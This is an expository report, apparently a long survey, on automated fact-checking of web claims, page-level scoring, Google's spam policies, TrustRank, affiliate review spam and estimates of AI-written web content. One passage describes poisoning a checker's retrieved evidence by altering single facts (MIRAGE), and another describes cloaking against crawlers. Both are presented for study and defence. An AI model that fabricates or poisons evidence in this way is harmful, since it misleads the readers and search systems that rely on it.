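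Language models can read such sentences directly, which has led to a more flexible approach called claim checking. *FActScore* (2023) splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks them against a chosen source of knowledge. The score is the share of facts that the source supports. SAFE, a system from 2024, checks facts against Google search results instead. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE uses a language model to split the text, write search queries for each fact and judge whether the results support it.

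A checker would extract three statements from the sentence "The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1899, is the most beautiful building in Paris and stands on the Left Bank." It should find evidence against the date and for the location. No evidence could settle which building is the most beautiful, and *VERISCORE* (2024) describes a checker that tries to leave such statements out.

Searching separately for every claim wastes effort, because claims on one page often concern the same subject. Zheng and colleagues built their own checker, EAVer, which groups related claims, searches only for the groups it is unsure about, and reuses what it finds. They compared it with earlier systems on two sets of AI-written answers. The table shows each system's macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims, and the share of unsupported claims it wrongly accepted. Where a cell has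 two figures, they are the results for the two test sets in order.

| Checker | Searches per text | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 65 / 72 | 69% / 42% |
| FActScore | 36 | 65 / 65 | 57% / 47% |
| SAFE | 107 | 63 / 62 | 64% / 66% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 63 / 61 | 55% / 50% |
| FIRE | 38 | 63 / 69 | 64% / 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 71 / 65 | 38% / 36% |
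| EAVer | 3 | 73 / 74 | 42% / 36% |

EAVer greatly reduced the number of searches but still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. It runs on a small, 8-billion-parameter model, and the comparison does not include a leading model that can search, so these figures are not the best claim checking can do.

Checkers do considerably better with larger models and more thorough searches. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested them on claims from AI-written research reports, where the evidence is often spread across several scientific papers. SAFE, using GPT-4.1, was right on 55.9% of the claims. The paper's own system, which reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them, was right on 83.4% with the same model and 87.2% with GPT-5.

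The right answers for this test were hard to establish. The researchers recruited specialists with doctoral-level expertise to check claims, and hid some with known answers among the rest. Working alone, the specialists were right on only 60.8% of the hidden claims. After reviewing the verdicts and evidence of three successive AI checkers, they were right on 90.9%. Two of those checkers were versions of the system under test, so the final labels may favor its way of reasoning. But the system also did well on two older test sets, agreeing with 82–85% of their labels.

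Finding the evidence is now often harder than reading it. *LiveFact* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 evidence that contradicted 1,390 fake claims. GPT-5.2 labelled 83% of them fake and only three real, and its remaining errors came mainly from excessive caution. In *SciTrue* (2026), a system that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 was given the relevant evidence and scored 96.2% on pairs of scientific claims. However, it took advantage of the pairing, and claims on a web page don't come in pairs.

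Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, had the same model check 293 claims twice, first searching only small collections of relevant evidence and then the full collections, which included about 20 million Wikipedia passages. The model's accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full collections, and letting it search repeatedly did not recover the loss.

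A model may also fail to reach a verdict even when it has the evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the same team gave several open models identical evidence for 300 claims. A model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186, while one from the same family with 27 billion was right on only 156 and declined to decide much more often. Declining is useful in a tool that passes doubtful claims to a person, but a search engine has to rank a page even without a verdict.

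### From claims to a verdict on a page

Small error rates on claims become large error rates on pages. Suppose that a checker is right on 95% of claims, true or false, and that its mistakes are independent. If a page has 20 claims, all true, the checker has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of judging all of them correctly. For 95% of such pages to pass without a false alarm, it would have to be right on about 99.74% of claims.

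A search engine could tolerate one flagged claim per page, but it would then miss many pages that contain an error. The table compares the two rules for pages with 20 claims.

| Rule | Wholly accurate pages that pass | Pages with one false claim that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No flagged claims | 36% | 2% |
| At most one flagged claim | 74% | 40% |

If 100 of 1,000 pages contain one false claim and the rest contain none, the strict rule catches 98 of the 100 but also fails 577 of the 900 accurate pages, so its precision is only 15%. If the checker's mistakes cluster on certain pages, such as those about obscure subjects, more of the accurate pages will pass overall, but pages about obscure subjects will fail more often.

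Most actual checkers recognise fewer than 95% of true claims. DeepFact's system with GPT-5 recognised 91.9% of the supported claims in its test, and at that rate only 18% of pages with 20 true claims would pass the strict rule. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) tested a checker that searches the web only when its language model's confidence is low. With GPT-4o-mini, it recognised 84% of true claims, and at that rate 3% of such pages would pass.

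Checkers also look better in tests that contain many false claims. In Xie and colleagues' test, a quarter of the claims were false, and 61% of those that FIRE flagged as false using GPT-4o-mini were false. If only 5% of the claims had been false, the same error rates would mean that only about 20% of the flagged claims were false. One way to raise the share of false claims is to check only what readers doubt. *Fact-check?* (2026) studied posts that users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to verify. Of the posts that Grok labelled either true or false, it labelled 51.4% true and the rest false.

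Even a checker that made no mistakes would need a rule for combining its results into a rating for the whole page, for example when a page has 18 supported claims, one false claim and one that nobody can check.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count supported claims as a share of all claims | 18/20 | 90% |
| Leave out the uncheckable claim | 18/19 | 95% |
| Give the uncheckable claim the benefit of the doubt | 19/20 | 95% |
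| Count the false claim ten times because it is dangerous | 18/29 | 62% |
| Reject any page with a false claim | – | Fail |

FActScore uses the first rule and gives every fact the same weight. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists equal weighting among the method's basic assumptions. It also lists the assumptions that nobody could dispute whether a source supports a fact and that the source does not contradict itself. Equal weighting would be a serious mistake for the magazine article about lead in tap water, because the article would score 95% if "boiling removes lead" were its only false claim out of 20.

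An average is also easy to inflate. Adding 20 trivial but true claims to the page in the table would raise its score under the first rule from 90% to 95%, even though the false claim would still be there. FActScore does not penalize a page for leaving things out, so a page consisting of one true sentence would score 100%.

A classifier that rejected every page containing an error would be far too strict. Bayer (2025), in *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, asked ChatGPT 5 to find an error in the article featured on Wikipedia's front page each day for a month. In 28 of 31 articles, it found at least one that he considered valid. The classifier would have rejected nearly all of these articles, which are among Wikipedia's best. ChatGPT was also wrong fairly often, since Bayer confirmed only 38 of the 56 errors it reported.

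Scores can vary even when the text and the rule stay the same. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) ran the same scoring method twice and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the texts. Checking the claims in AI-written biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the original evidence lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points for methods that produced long texts. A website owner whose page scored 80% could not tell how much of the missing 20% came from the page and how much came from the scoring.

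### What checking would cost

The cheapest checkers cost about as much as AI-text detection, but the most accurate ones cost far more. The table uses the costs per claim that researchers reported to estimate the cost of checking a page with 20 claims. The accuracy figures for FIRE (Xie and colleagues) and DeepFact (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues) come from different tests, so they do not show which system is better.

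| Checker | Accuracy on claims | Cost per page | Cost per million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE with GPT-4o-mini | about 81% | $0.02 | $20,000 |
| FIRE with o1-preview | about 83% | $4.64 | $4.6 million |
| DeepFact with GPT-4.1, ten claims at a time | 76% | $4.20 | $4.2 million |
| DeepFact with GPT-4.1, one claim at a time | 83% | $23.20 | $23.2 million |

For FIRE, using a model that cost hundreds of times more to run added only about two percentage points. At these prices, a single check of the 2 billion pages that Dong and colleagues' extractors processed would cost about $40 million with the cheapest option and $46 billion with the most expensive. Prices for a given level of ability may well fall, but pages change and would need checking again.

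A search engine could concentrate on checking pages that rank high for medical or financial queries, where false claims do the most harm. It could also reuse its results, because misleading claims often repeat. *Attacks by Content* (2025) recommends consulting databases of earlier fact-checks for this reason. For example, once the search engine had established that boiling water does not remove lead, it could apply that result to every page that claims it does.

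### Claims that the evidence does not settle

Some claims leave no evidence for a checker to find. A reviewer may write that a pushchair's wheel came off after three weeks, and a marketer may invent a laboratory test in which a filter removed 99% of lead. There may be no other record of either claim. Many checkers would give both the same label as a false claim, because they look only for supporting evidence. A search engine that relied on those labels would demote honest first-hand reports, which are often what readers want most. If it instead accepted claims that it couldn't check, invented tests would pass.

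Better models can help by identifying claims they lack the evidence to judge. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models 35 claims for which the evidence was insufficient, and told them they could give that as their answer. GPT-5.6 Terra still declared about 9% of the claims true or false, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 20%. Even a model that identified every such claim could not supply the missing evidence, and someone would still have to decide how those claims should affect the page's rank.

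Models can also give a one-sided verdict when the evidence is mixed. One of Xu's examples is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes the claim for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models was given both parts and still called the claim false, with an average confidence of 96%. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave a one-sided verdict about 30% of the time, even though the instructions included examples of when to answer "conflicting". With neutral instructions, the rate was 59–64% across the four models.

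The models already had evidence from both sides, so searching for more would not have prevented these errors. Better use of the models might have, because when Xu asked two of them separately whether the evidence was mixed, they recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims they had got wrong. Xu relied on the test set's labels, which nobody had independently checked, so some of the one-sided verdicts may have been reasonable. But other tests have found a similar weakness. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), every system scored close to zero on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

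A new finding that contradicts the consensus is even harder to judge. On the day a medical journal publishes a trial showing that a standard treatment does not work, nearly all the existing evidence supports the treatment. A claim checker would probably flag the report of the trial and pass the outdated advice. DeepFact acknowledges that its system can only compare claims with existing literature and cannot run experiments. A more capable model could examine the trial's methods and notice that it was larger and better designed than earlier ones. But it could not tell from reading alone whether the result will hold up or whether the report is a well-written fraud.

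### True statements that mislead

A page can deceive readers even if every claim on it is true. Suppose a company's page about making tap water safe correctly states that its filter removes 99% of chlorine. If the filter doesn't remove lead, a reader with lead pipes could be badly misled. Yet every claim on the page would pass the checks, and its FActScore would be 100%.

A checker needs information about what a page could have included to detect an omission. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a method that compares a news article with other material on the subject and puts the missing fact into words, so that a classifier can use its meaning. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight common kinds of omission in news, such as leaving out comparative figures, playing down risks and ignoring who was responsible. Omission alone does not show that an article is misleading, because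 every article leaves things out. Real news was more likely than misinformation to simplify complex issues.

Models are getting better at spotting misleading omissions, and training seems to matter more than size. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested whether models could tell when a news preview gave a different impression from the full article. Open models often failed, but a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained for the task did as well as or better than one with 235 billion. The test supplied the full context, whereas a checker on the web would have to find it and then judge which missing facts matter to the reader. For example, the filter page leaves out nothing that matters to someone whose only concern is the taste of chlorine.

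Opinion writing may contain little or nothing to check. *VERISCORE* found about two checkable claims per sentence in AI-written biographies but only 0.03 per sentence in AI-written stories. Reviews, essays and advice can contain many sentences whose value doesn't depend on whether they are true. A good model can separate most opinions from factual claims, but the errors can be basic. In an audit of 300 automatically extracted claims for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, both auditors judged that 24 were not claims at all. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but an accuracy score would still give no reason to rank a thoughtful film review above a lazy one.

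### When the evidence comes from a polluted web

Claim checkers usually search the same web that they are supposed to judge, and highly ranked pages are not always good evidence. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* used Google to collect 10,000 highly ranked pages for 1,000 questions. A language model compared the pages with reference answers and judged only 52% of them correct. The other 48% did not necessarily all contain false claims, because some may not have answered the question.

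AI-written reference works can add to the problem, even though AI text has not measurably lowered accuracy on the web as a whole. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, reports that articles in this AI-written encyclopedia were often copied almost entirely from Wikipedia, and that the parts that differed were error-prone and poorly sourced. A checker that found the same fact in both might count two sources where there was really one. By January 2026, ChatGPT 5.2 was citing Grokipedia as a source in some of its answers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?*

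Someone could also falsify the evidence deliberately. *MIRAGE* (2026) simulates this by having a language model alter passages retrieved by a search. In the simplest version, the model changes only one fact, such as a year or a place. The altered passage is still fluent and relevant, so a language-quality filter or an ordinary search ranking would probably not reject it.

If some of the evidence is still accurate, a better model can detect that two passages disagree, look for an official record and give less weight to sites that copy from each other. *Attacks by Content* mentions a defence that can work as long as the attacker controls only some of the retrieved passages. But if every retrieved passage gives the Eiffel Tower's date as 1899, a model that relies on them will confirm the wrong year. To avoid the error, it would have to rely on what it learned in training instead, and that might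 not include the date of a less famous building.

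## What makes a page spam, and how spam is found

An accurate, well-written page can still be spam, because researchers define spam by its purpose. In 2004, *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, by Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, described web spam as pages that "exist only to mislead search engines" into sending people to certain websites. Optimizing a page to rank well does not by itself make it spam. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some form of SEO.

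### Purpose, scale and use to the reader

In March 2024, Google widened its spam policy against "automatically-generated content" into a policy on scaled content abuse. Under the old policy, automation counted as spam only if its main aim was to manipulate rankings. According to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), the new policy applies "no matter whether content is produced through automation, human efforts, or some combination". Google made the change because it was no longer always clear whether automation alone had produced a page, and it can now act without determining this.

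The policy combines purpose, scale and lack of use to the reader, and a page can have some of these without the others. An online shop may have a hundred thousand product pages that customers need. A hobbyist's blog may be useful only to its author but not be written to rank in search results. A single worthless page written to rank is not scaled content abuse, although it may break another rule.

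Google's current examples of spam include AI-generated pages that add nothing for users, copied text that has been translated or reworded, and pages stitched together from other pages. Google also lists spreading content over several websites to hide how much of it there is, which can defeat a filter that only counts the pages on each site.

In the same 2024 announcement, Google said that its main ranking systems now used a variety of signals to identify helpful content, rather than a single signal or system.

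### What a single page does not show

For many kinds of spam, the decisive evidence is somewhere other than on the page. The table gives examples based on Google's policies.

| Practice | What the page may look like | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled content abuse | An ordinary short article | The owner's other pages and sites |
| Doorway pages | A page for customers in one city | Near-identical pages for other cities |
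| Expired domain abuse | A casino review | Old copies of the site, from when it belonged to a school |
| Cloaking | A travel guide | The page about discount drugs that visitors see instead |
| Abuse of a site's reputation | A product review | The rest of the host site, and copies elsewhere |

Cloaking defeats even an accurate classifier if it reads only the text a crawler collects. The spammer's server recognises the crawler and sends it a different page from the one visitors get, so the classifier never scores what visitors see.

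When a site may be lending out its reputation, Google has a person review it. The reviewer considers whether the design and quality of the suspect pages match the rest of the site, who claims to have written them, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. In one of Google's examples, a well-known business publication hosts an article with links to a marketplace for CBD oils. The article has no named author or editor, readers cannot reach it from the publication's main page, and its text duplicates text from the marketplace. Google would probably act against it. In another, a freelancer writes a cooking section for a news site, with interviews that appear only there. Google would probably leave this section alone, even though it comes from an outsider and contains affiliate links.

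The consequences depend on where the searcher is. Google may take manual action against pages that break this rule for searchers outside the European Economic Area. For searchers inside it, Google may instead separate those pages from the main site so that they rank on their own merits.

### Google's raters and spam updates

Google also pays about 16,000 people, through outside companies, to rate its search results. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* that no single rating can move a page up or down. Google pools the ratings to test changes to its ranking, and court records show that the ratings are also part of its systems' training data. One pooled measure runs from 0 to 100, and a Google vice president estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower it by about half a point.

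Google's manual for raters, the *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025), reserves its "Lowest" rating for several kinds of page, including those made at scale with nothing original or useful to visitors. Raters should give this rating if they strongly suspect scaled content abuse "after looking at several pages on the website", even if they are unsure whether AI was involved. Under the manual, AI use alone does not determine a page's rating, but a page made almost entirely of copied, paraphrased or AI-generated material is rated Lowest if it also shows little or no effort, originality or added value.

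Inaccuracy can also lead to the lowest rating. The manual gives the example of an article about praying mantises that drifts into "praying mollusks" and claims that no snakes are poisonous. Google tells raters that software probably wrote it without human editing, but that its errors would justify the lowest rating however it was made. Another example is an article about moving babies from breast milk to whole milk. The site presents itself as a resource for parents, but states in its terms of use that the articles are only for AI enthusiasts and may contain errors.

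These ratings could be used to train a single quality classifier, but "Lowest" can mean spam, falsehood, deception or hatred, and a classifier that predicted only the rating would not identify which of these problems a page had. It would also lack much of the raters' evidence. Raters look at other pages on the site, search for sentences that may be copied, and check the Internet Archive for earlier versions. A classifier given only the article about milk, for example, would have no access to the terms of use.

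On October 1, 2026, Google gave site owners firmer advice about accuracy, telling those who use AI to "manually factcheck and review" all of the resulting content before publishing it (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines*). Google said the change brought its documentation into line with presentations it was already giving to developers.

The automated side of enforcement changes more often. Google runs its spam detection constantly and announces notable improvements to it, for example to SpamBrain, as "spam updates". It had released four in 2026 by October:

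| Spam update | Dates | Time to roll out |
|---|---|---|
| March | March 24–25 | Less than a day |
| June | From June 24 | About 2 days |
| August | August 18–21 | 2 days and 16 hours |
| September | September 24 – October 8 | Nearly 14 days |

Search Engine Journal (2026) notes that Google announced no new kinds of spam policy with the August update. Schwartz (2026), in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out*, reports that the September update seemed to have a large effect on rankings. Google called it "normal", which puzzled Schwartz because it took much longer than the others. In its notices, Google gives dates and says the updates apply worldwide and in all languages, but it gives no error rates. Outsiders can see that rankings moved but not how many of the demoted pages were spam.

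### Word statistics and trusted links

Early spam filters measured features of a page's text. One useful feature is how well the page compresses. A compression program stores a repeated phrase once and refers back to it. A page that repeats "cheap phone deals" 500 times therefore shrinks to a tiny fraction of its size, while ordinary prose shrinks much less.

*Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006) combined several such measures in a classifier and tested it on 17,168 pages that people had already judged. The classifier caught 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages (86.2%) and wrongly flagged 199 non-spam pages. Its precision was 91%, and its false positive rate was about 1.3%.

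This is a strong result for a method that uses no information about a page's meaning. But nearly 14% of the test pages were spam. If only 2% had been spam, the same error rates would have given a precision of 57%.

Spammers could respond by using text with ordinary statistics, which they could get by copying real pages, replacing some words with synonyms or joining passages from several sites. Google now lists all of these practices as abuse. A copied article has the same word lengths, sentence patterns and compressibility as the original. Language models let spammers produce text with ordinary statistics that has no original for a search engine to find.

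Other filters used links instead of text. *Know your neighbors* (Castillo, Donato and colleagues, 2006) lists "propagating trust or distrust through links" among the methods against link spam. The best-known method of this kind is TrustRank, which researchers at Stanford and Yahoo proposed in 2004. It relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to spam. People first choose a small set of known good pages, called seeds. Trust then spreads from the seeds through links, and each page divides the trust it passes on equally among the pages it links to. A little trust is lost at every step, so pages far from any seed get less.

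Suppose a health department's page is a seed with a trust of 1 and links to four pages, and every page passes on 85% of its trust. Each of the four pages receives 0.85/4, or about 0.21. If one of them links to two more pages, each of those receives 0.85 × 0.21/2, or about 0.09. Ten thousand spam sites whose only incoming links are from one another receive no trust. PageRank is easier to fool this way because it gives every page a small starting score, which a ring of spam sites can pool and direct to one page.

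Spammers can counter TrustRank by getting links from trusted pages. Google's banned practices include buying links, leaving them in forum comments and adding pages to hacked sites. A spammer can also buy a trusted domain after its owner lets it expire. If the charity in the example gave up its domain, the buyer would inherit its trust of 0.21 for as long as the health department's link remained. Bevendorff and colleagues found from archived pages that some spam sites in their study had quite likely been sold or hijacked.

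TrustRank can also be unfair to honest new sites. A new site with excellent pages has no trust until a trusted site, or a site connected to one, links to it. Until then, its TrustRank score is the same as an isolated spam site's.

### Spam in searches for product reviews

To find out how much spam gets past modern search engines, Bevendorff and colleagues made 7,392 queries by putting the word "best" in front of product categories, as in "best headphones". They collected the top 20 results for each query from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They first did this in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, collecting 6.6 million results in total. DuckDuckGo's results were extremely similar to Bing's, so the study in effect compares Bing and Google.

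They also ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that covers 200 million popular web pages. ChatNoir uses BM25, a standard formula that scores a page mainly by how often the query's words appear in it, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for the page's length. It ignores links, and spammers have little reason to optimise their pages for it, so it served as a baseline.

The first two rows of the table give shares of pages, and the other rows give shares of the most frequent websites, which the researchers sorted by hand. A "review farm" publishes low-effort product lists in bulk, along with some superficial articles. A "spam" site has product lists that look generated and no real editorial content.

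| | Startpage (Google) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir | All pages in ChatNoir's collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% | 2.35% |
| Pages that look like reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% | 7% |
| Spam sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% | – |
| Review farms | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% | – |
| Authentic review sites | 2% | 3% | 5% | 0% | – |

The gap between 29% and 2.35% exaggerates the problem, because a search for reviews should find more affiliate links than a random sample of the web. ChatNoir is a fairer comparison, although it found fewer reviews than Startpage or Bing. If affiliate pages had increased in proportion to reviews, ChatNoir's 18% would correspond to about 25% for Startpage and 27% for Bing. By this rough calculation, Startpage's 29% is only slightly higher than its share of reviews would explain, while Bing's 42% is much higher.

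Pages near the top of the results had more affiliate links on average. Across the 20 positions, the correlation between a position's number and its average number of affiliate links was −0.99, which is negative because the top result is number 1. The researchers left out pages with more than 40 affiliate links, so a few extreme spam pages did not cause this pattern. They found no clear relationship between position and ordinary links over the same 20 positions.

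Higher-ranked pages were also longer, easier to read and more repetitive. One measure of repetition is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The best pan is the best pan" has four different words out of seven, a ratio of 0.57. The ratio tended to be lower near the top, with a correlation of 0.59, but this relationship disappeared within the top five. Long texts also have lower ratios than short ones because common words keep recurring, so the length of high-ranking pages may partly explain their lower ratios. Of the page types studied, reviews with affiliate links had the lowest ratios.

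These correlations are between averages over many pages. They do not show that affiliate links help a page rank, and the number of links on a single page predicts its rank poorly. Affiliate links are also a poor test for spam. Every page with more than 100 affiliate links that the researchers inspected came from a spam site, but honest reviewers use affiliate links too, and Google's policy allows them throughout a page.

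Google's updates reduced affiliate spam, but mostly for a short time, and affiliate pages slowly recovered between updates. Two updates in August and September 2022 had the strongest effect, lowering the rank of all the major sites and removing several spam sites entirely. Updates in February and April 2023 produced smaller drops in the number of affiliate links on the most heavily linked pages. Some spam sites disappeared within two weeks of an update, while others, such as findthisbest.com, lasted through several rounds of data collection, though they often vanished for a while after an update.

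Some progress lasted. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, and Bing cut the number of affiliate links on its most heavily linked pages by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though it remained high. But over the same year, the type-token ratio fell in all the search engines, which Bevendorff and colleagues take as a sign that text quality may not have improved. They suspected that some of the pages were AI-generated but did not test for it. The study also ended six months before Google introduced its policy on scaled content abuse, so it cannot show how well that policy works.

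### When experts disagree about what is spam

The hand-sorted categories in that study came from its two main authors, who labelled the websites independently. They chose the same category for 76% of them. Given how often each author used each category, they would have agreed on about 20% by chance, so their kappa was

(0.76 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.70.

Researchers usually call this substantial agreement. But the same two authors reached a kappa of 0.96 when they judged whether a page was a review at all, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their disagreements. They split between magazine and review farm in seven cases, and between review farm and spam in five. Bevendorff and colleagues blame the low standards of affiliate content in general, which make it hard to say where acceptable pages end and spam begins.

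A classifier needs labelled examples, so it would inherit this uncertainty. If a developer trained one to reproduce the first author's labels perfectly, its measured accuracy would be 100%, yet the second author would still disagree with its labels for 24% of the sites. A reported accuracy of 95% on such a task may show mainly that the classifier has learned one person's idea of what counts as spam.

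How people settle disagreements over labels also affects what a classifier learns. Bevendorff and colleagues gave each disputed site the more favorable label. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to be lenient toward disputed sites, where detection would help a search engine most. If it flagged a disputed review farm as spam, the test would count a false positive, even though one of the two experts had also called the site spam. Adding raters and taking a majority vote would make the labels more stable, but some votes would be close, and the training data should record that.

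Labels can also go out of date. Several spam sites in the study began as apparently genuine review sites and later switched to mass-produced lists or copied Amazon search results, so a page's label could suddenly become wrong. Others deliberately mixed spam with ordinary articles, so a single label for the whole site would be wrong for many of its pages.

### Grouping accounts before judging their content

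Google's recent work on AI video spam starts with the publishers. In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, Mathur, Liu and colleagues describe a system that looks for groups of accounts probably controlled by one person or program. It uses technical signals that the platform collects, such as when accounts are active and how they use the upload tools. The system acts on a group only if it also contains similar content that appears AI-generated.

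A model first produces a short text summary of the frames, sound and transcripts of a channel's videos, along with signs of automation such as very frequent uploads. A version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, further trained on recent spam, then scores the channel from this summary. High scores lead to automatic enforcement and low scores to automatic approval, while people review the cases in between.

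The table shows how accurate these automatic decisions were. Recall is the share of relevant cases that the system caught. For approvals, the relevant cases are the acceptable ones.

| Type of content | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Violates the rules | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Approved | 93% | 95% |
| AI-generated nudity and sexual content | Violates the rules | 95% | 68% |
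| AI-generated nudity and sexual content | Approved | 88% | 95% |
| Generated shock and gore (child safety) | Approved | 72% | 95% |

The system mostly avoids punishing people wrongly, but it misses some violations as a result. It was right about 19 of every 20 synthetic-voice stories it judged to break the rules. It missed 17% of the violations in this category and 32% of those in the sexual category, which went uncaught unless a person found them. Its approvals were less reliable, and 28% of those in the child safety category were wrong.

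These results cover only content scoring, and Mathur and colleagues present them as training results. They give no precision figure for the grouping of accounts. They report that fewer than 1% of the system's decisions were overturned, but the true error rate could be higher because mistakes that nobody challenges may never be overturned.

The argument for grouping accounts is that judging videos one at a time makes spam easier to hide. Generative AI can make thousands of versions of the same video, each different enough to escape a filter that looks for copies. The spammer can also adjust each version until it falls just short of breaking a rule. A video that may look harmless on its own looks suspicious when linked accounts upload fifty like it at the same times. Grouping also saves computing time, and it protects individual creators who are experimenting with AI because the system mainly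 targets coordinated mass production.

This reasoning is plausible, and it resembles Chakraborty and colleagues' result that AI text becomes easier to detect when a detector has more samples from the same source. But Mathur and colleagues support it only with argument and earlier literature. They did not run the content classifier without the grouping, so their results do not show how much the grouping contributes.

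According to an abstract of the same work by Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026), the system closed 50,000 groups comprising 130,000 channels in six months. The average was 2.6 channels per group, so many of the groups must have been very small. Grouping also misses some spammers. In *The Synthetic Gap*, Jalali, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that signals of coordination "often have recall gaps", and that the videos may differ too much for the platform to recognise them as repeats. In their own system, several AI agents separately examine how the channels are related, how they behave and what they publish. Another agent then combines the findings into a verdict.

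A search engine could apply the same idea to web pages. It can detect when a site suddenly publishes ten thousand articles, or when hundreds of sites share a template and link to one another. Affiliate links can also help, because they usually contain a code that identifies whom the shop should pay, and two sites with the same code probably have the same owner. Of the five pages about lead in tap water, this approach could expose the health page copied onto a thousand domains and the generated list published with fifty thousand similar pages. It would give the search engine no reason to flag the utility's AI-written guide.

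But the accuracy figures cannot be carried over to web search. They are for videos in a few categories, such as synthetic-voice stories and sexual content, and useless product reviews may be harder to define. A video platform also has much more information about its publishers than a search engine does, because people need an account to upload videos and the platform can record how they use it. A website owner doesn't need a Google account and can spread pages over many domains and hosting companies, with a different affiliate code for each. The platform can close an account and remove its videos, while a search engine can only demote pages or leave them out of its results.

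On the web, many honest publishers also look coordinated. Hundreds of newspapers may publish the same wire story within an hour, and Google's spam policy explicitly allows this. A chain of clinics may use one template for all its local pages. Grouping can show that such pages have a common source, but a search engine would still have to judge whether they are useful.

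## How far AI origin, accuracy and spam coincide on the actual web

A good AI-text detector could serve as the single detector if AI-written pages and inaccurate spam were almost entirely the same pages. Researchers have recently begun to measure how much of the web is AI-written, and a few have compared AI-written pages with other pages.

### How much of the web AI has written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by the end of this period. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

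AI text is less common on sites that important sites link to. Visokay and colleagues divided domains into six groups by PageRank. The top group has about 900 domains, including those of the Internet Archive and the European Union, and 11.6% of its pages contained AI text. In the bottom group, which holds 90% of all domains, 27.5% of pages did. Many of these obscure sites are ordinary. Examples from the two lowest groups include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant.

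The share was also higher on .com domains (29.5%) than on .org (14.6%) or on .edu and .gov (about 6%). It was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

These figures are not simply the shares of pages that a detector flagged. In the notation of the formula for precision, a detector flags a share *cb* + *f*(1 − *b*) of all pages. Solving for the base rate *b* gives

*b* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

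Visokay and colleagues measured the false positive rate *f* by running an open version of Pangram on 30 crawls from before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text, and counting every flag as a mistake. The detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. They also ran the commercial version of Pangram on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged. This is good evidence that the open version's flags were mistakes.

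The share of AI pages that the detector catches, *c*, was measured on texts of known origin. The open version caught about 73% of fully AI-written English texts but only 36% of non-English ones. If it flags 27% of a set of English pages, with *f* at 4.5% and *c* at 72.5%, the formula puts the true share of AI pages at 33%.

In their full model, Visokay and colleagues apply this reasoning separately to pages that differ in language, length, domain type and link group. They also use Binoculars as a second detector on English pages and allow for uncertainty in the error rates.

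The estimate of *c* is the weaker of the two because it is based partly on text from 2023 models. If the detector caught 90% of the AI text on today's web, the same 27% flag rate would mean a true AI share of 26%. If it caught less than 73%, because newer models are harder to detect, the true share would be above 33%. The non-English estimate is even less certain because more than half of those pages are in languages that none of the test collections included.

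### Why other estimates range from 10% to 74%

In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI writing on 10% of English pages in a crawl from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' figure for English-only pages a month later was more than three times as high, although both studies used the same open detector.

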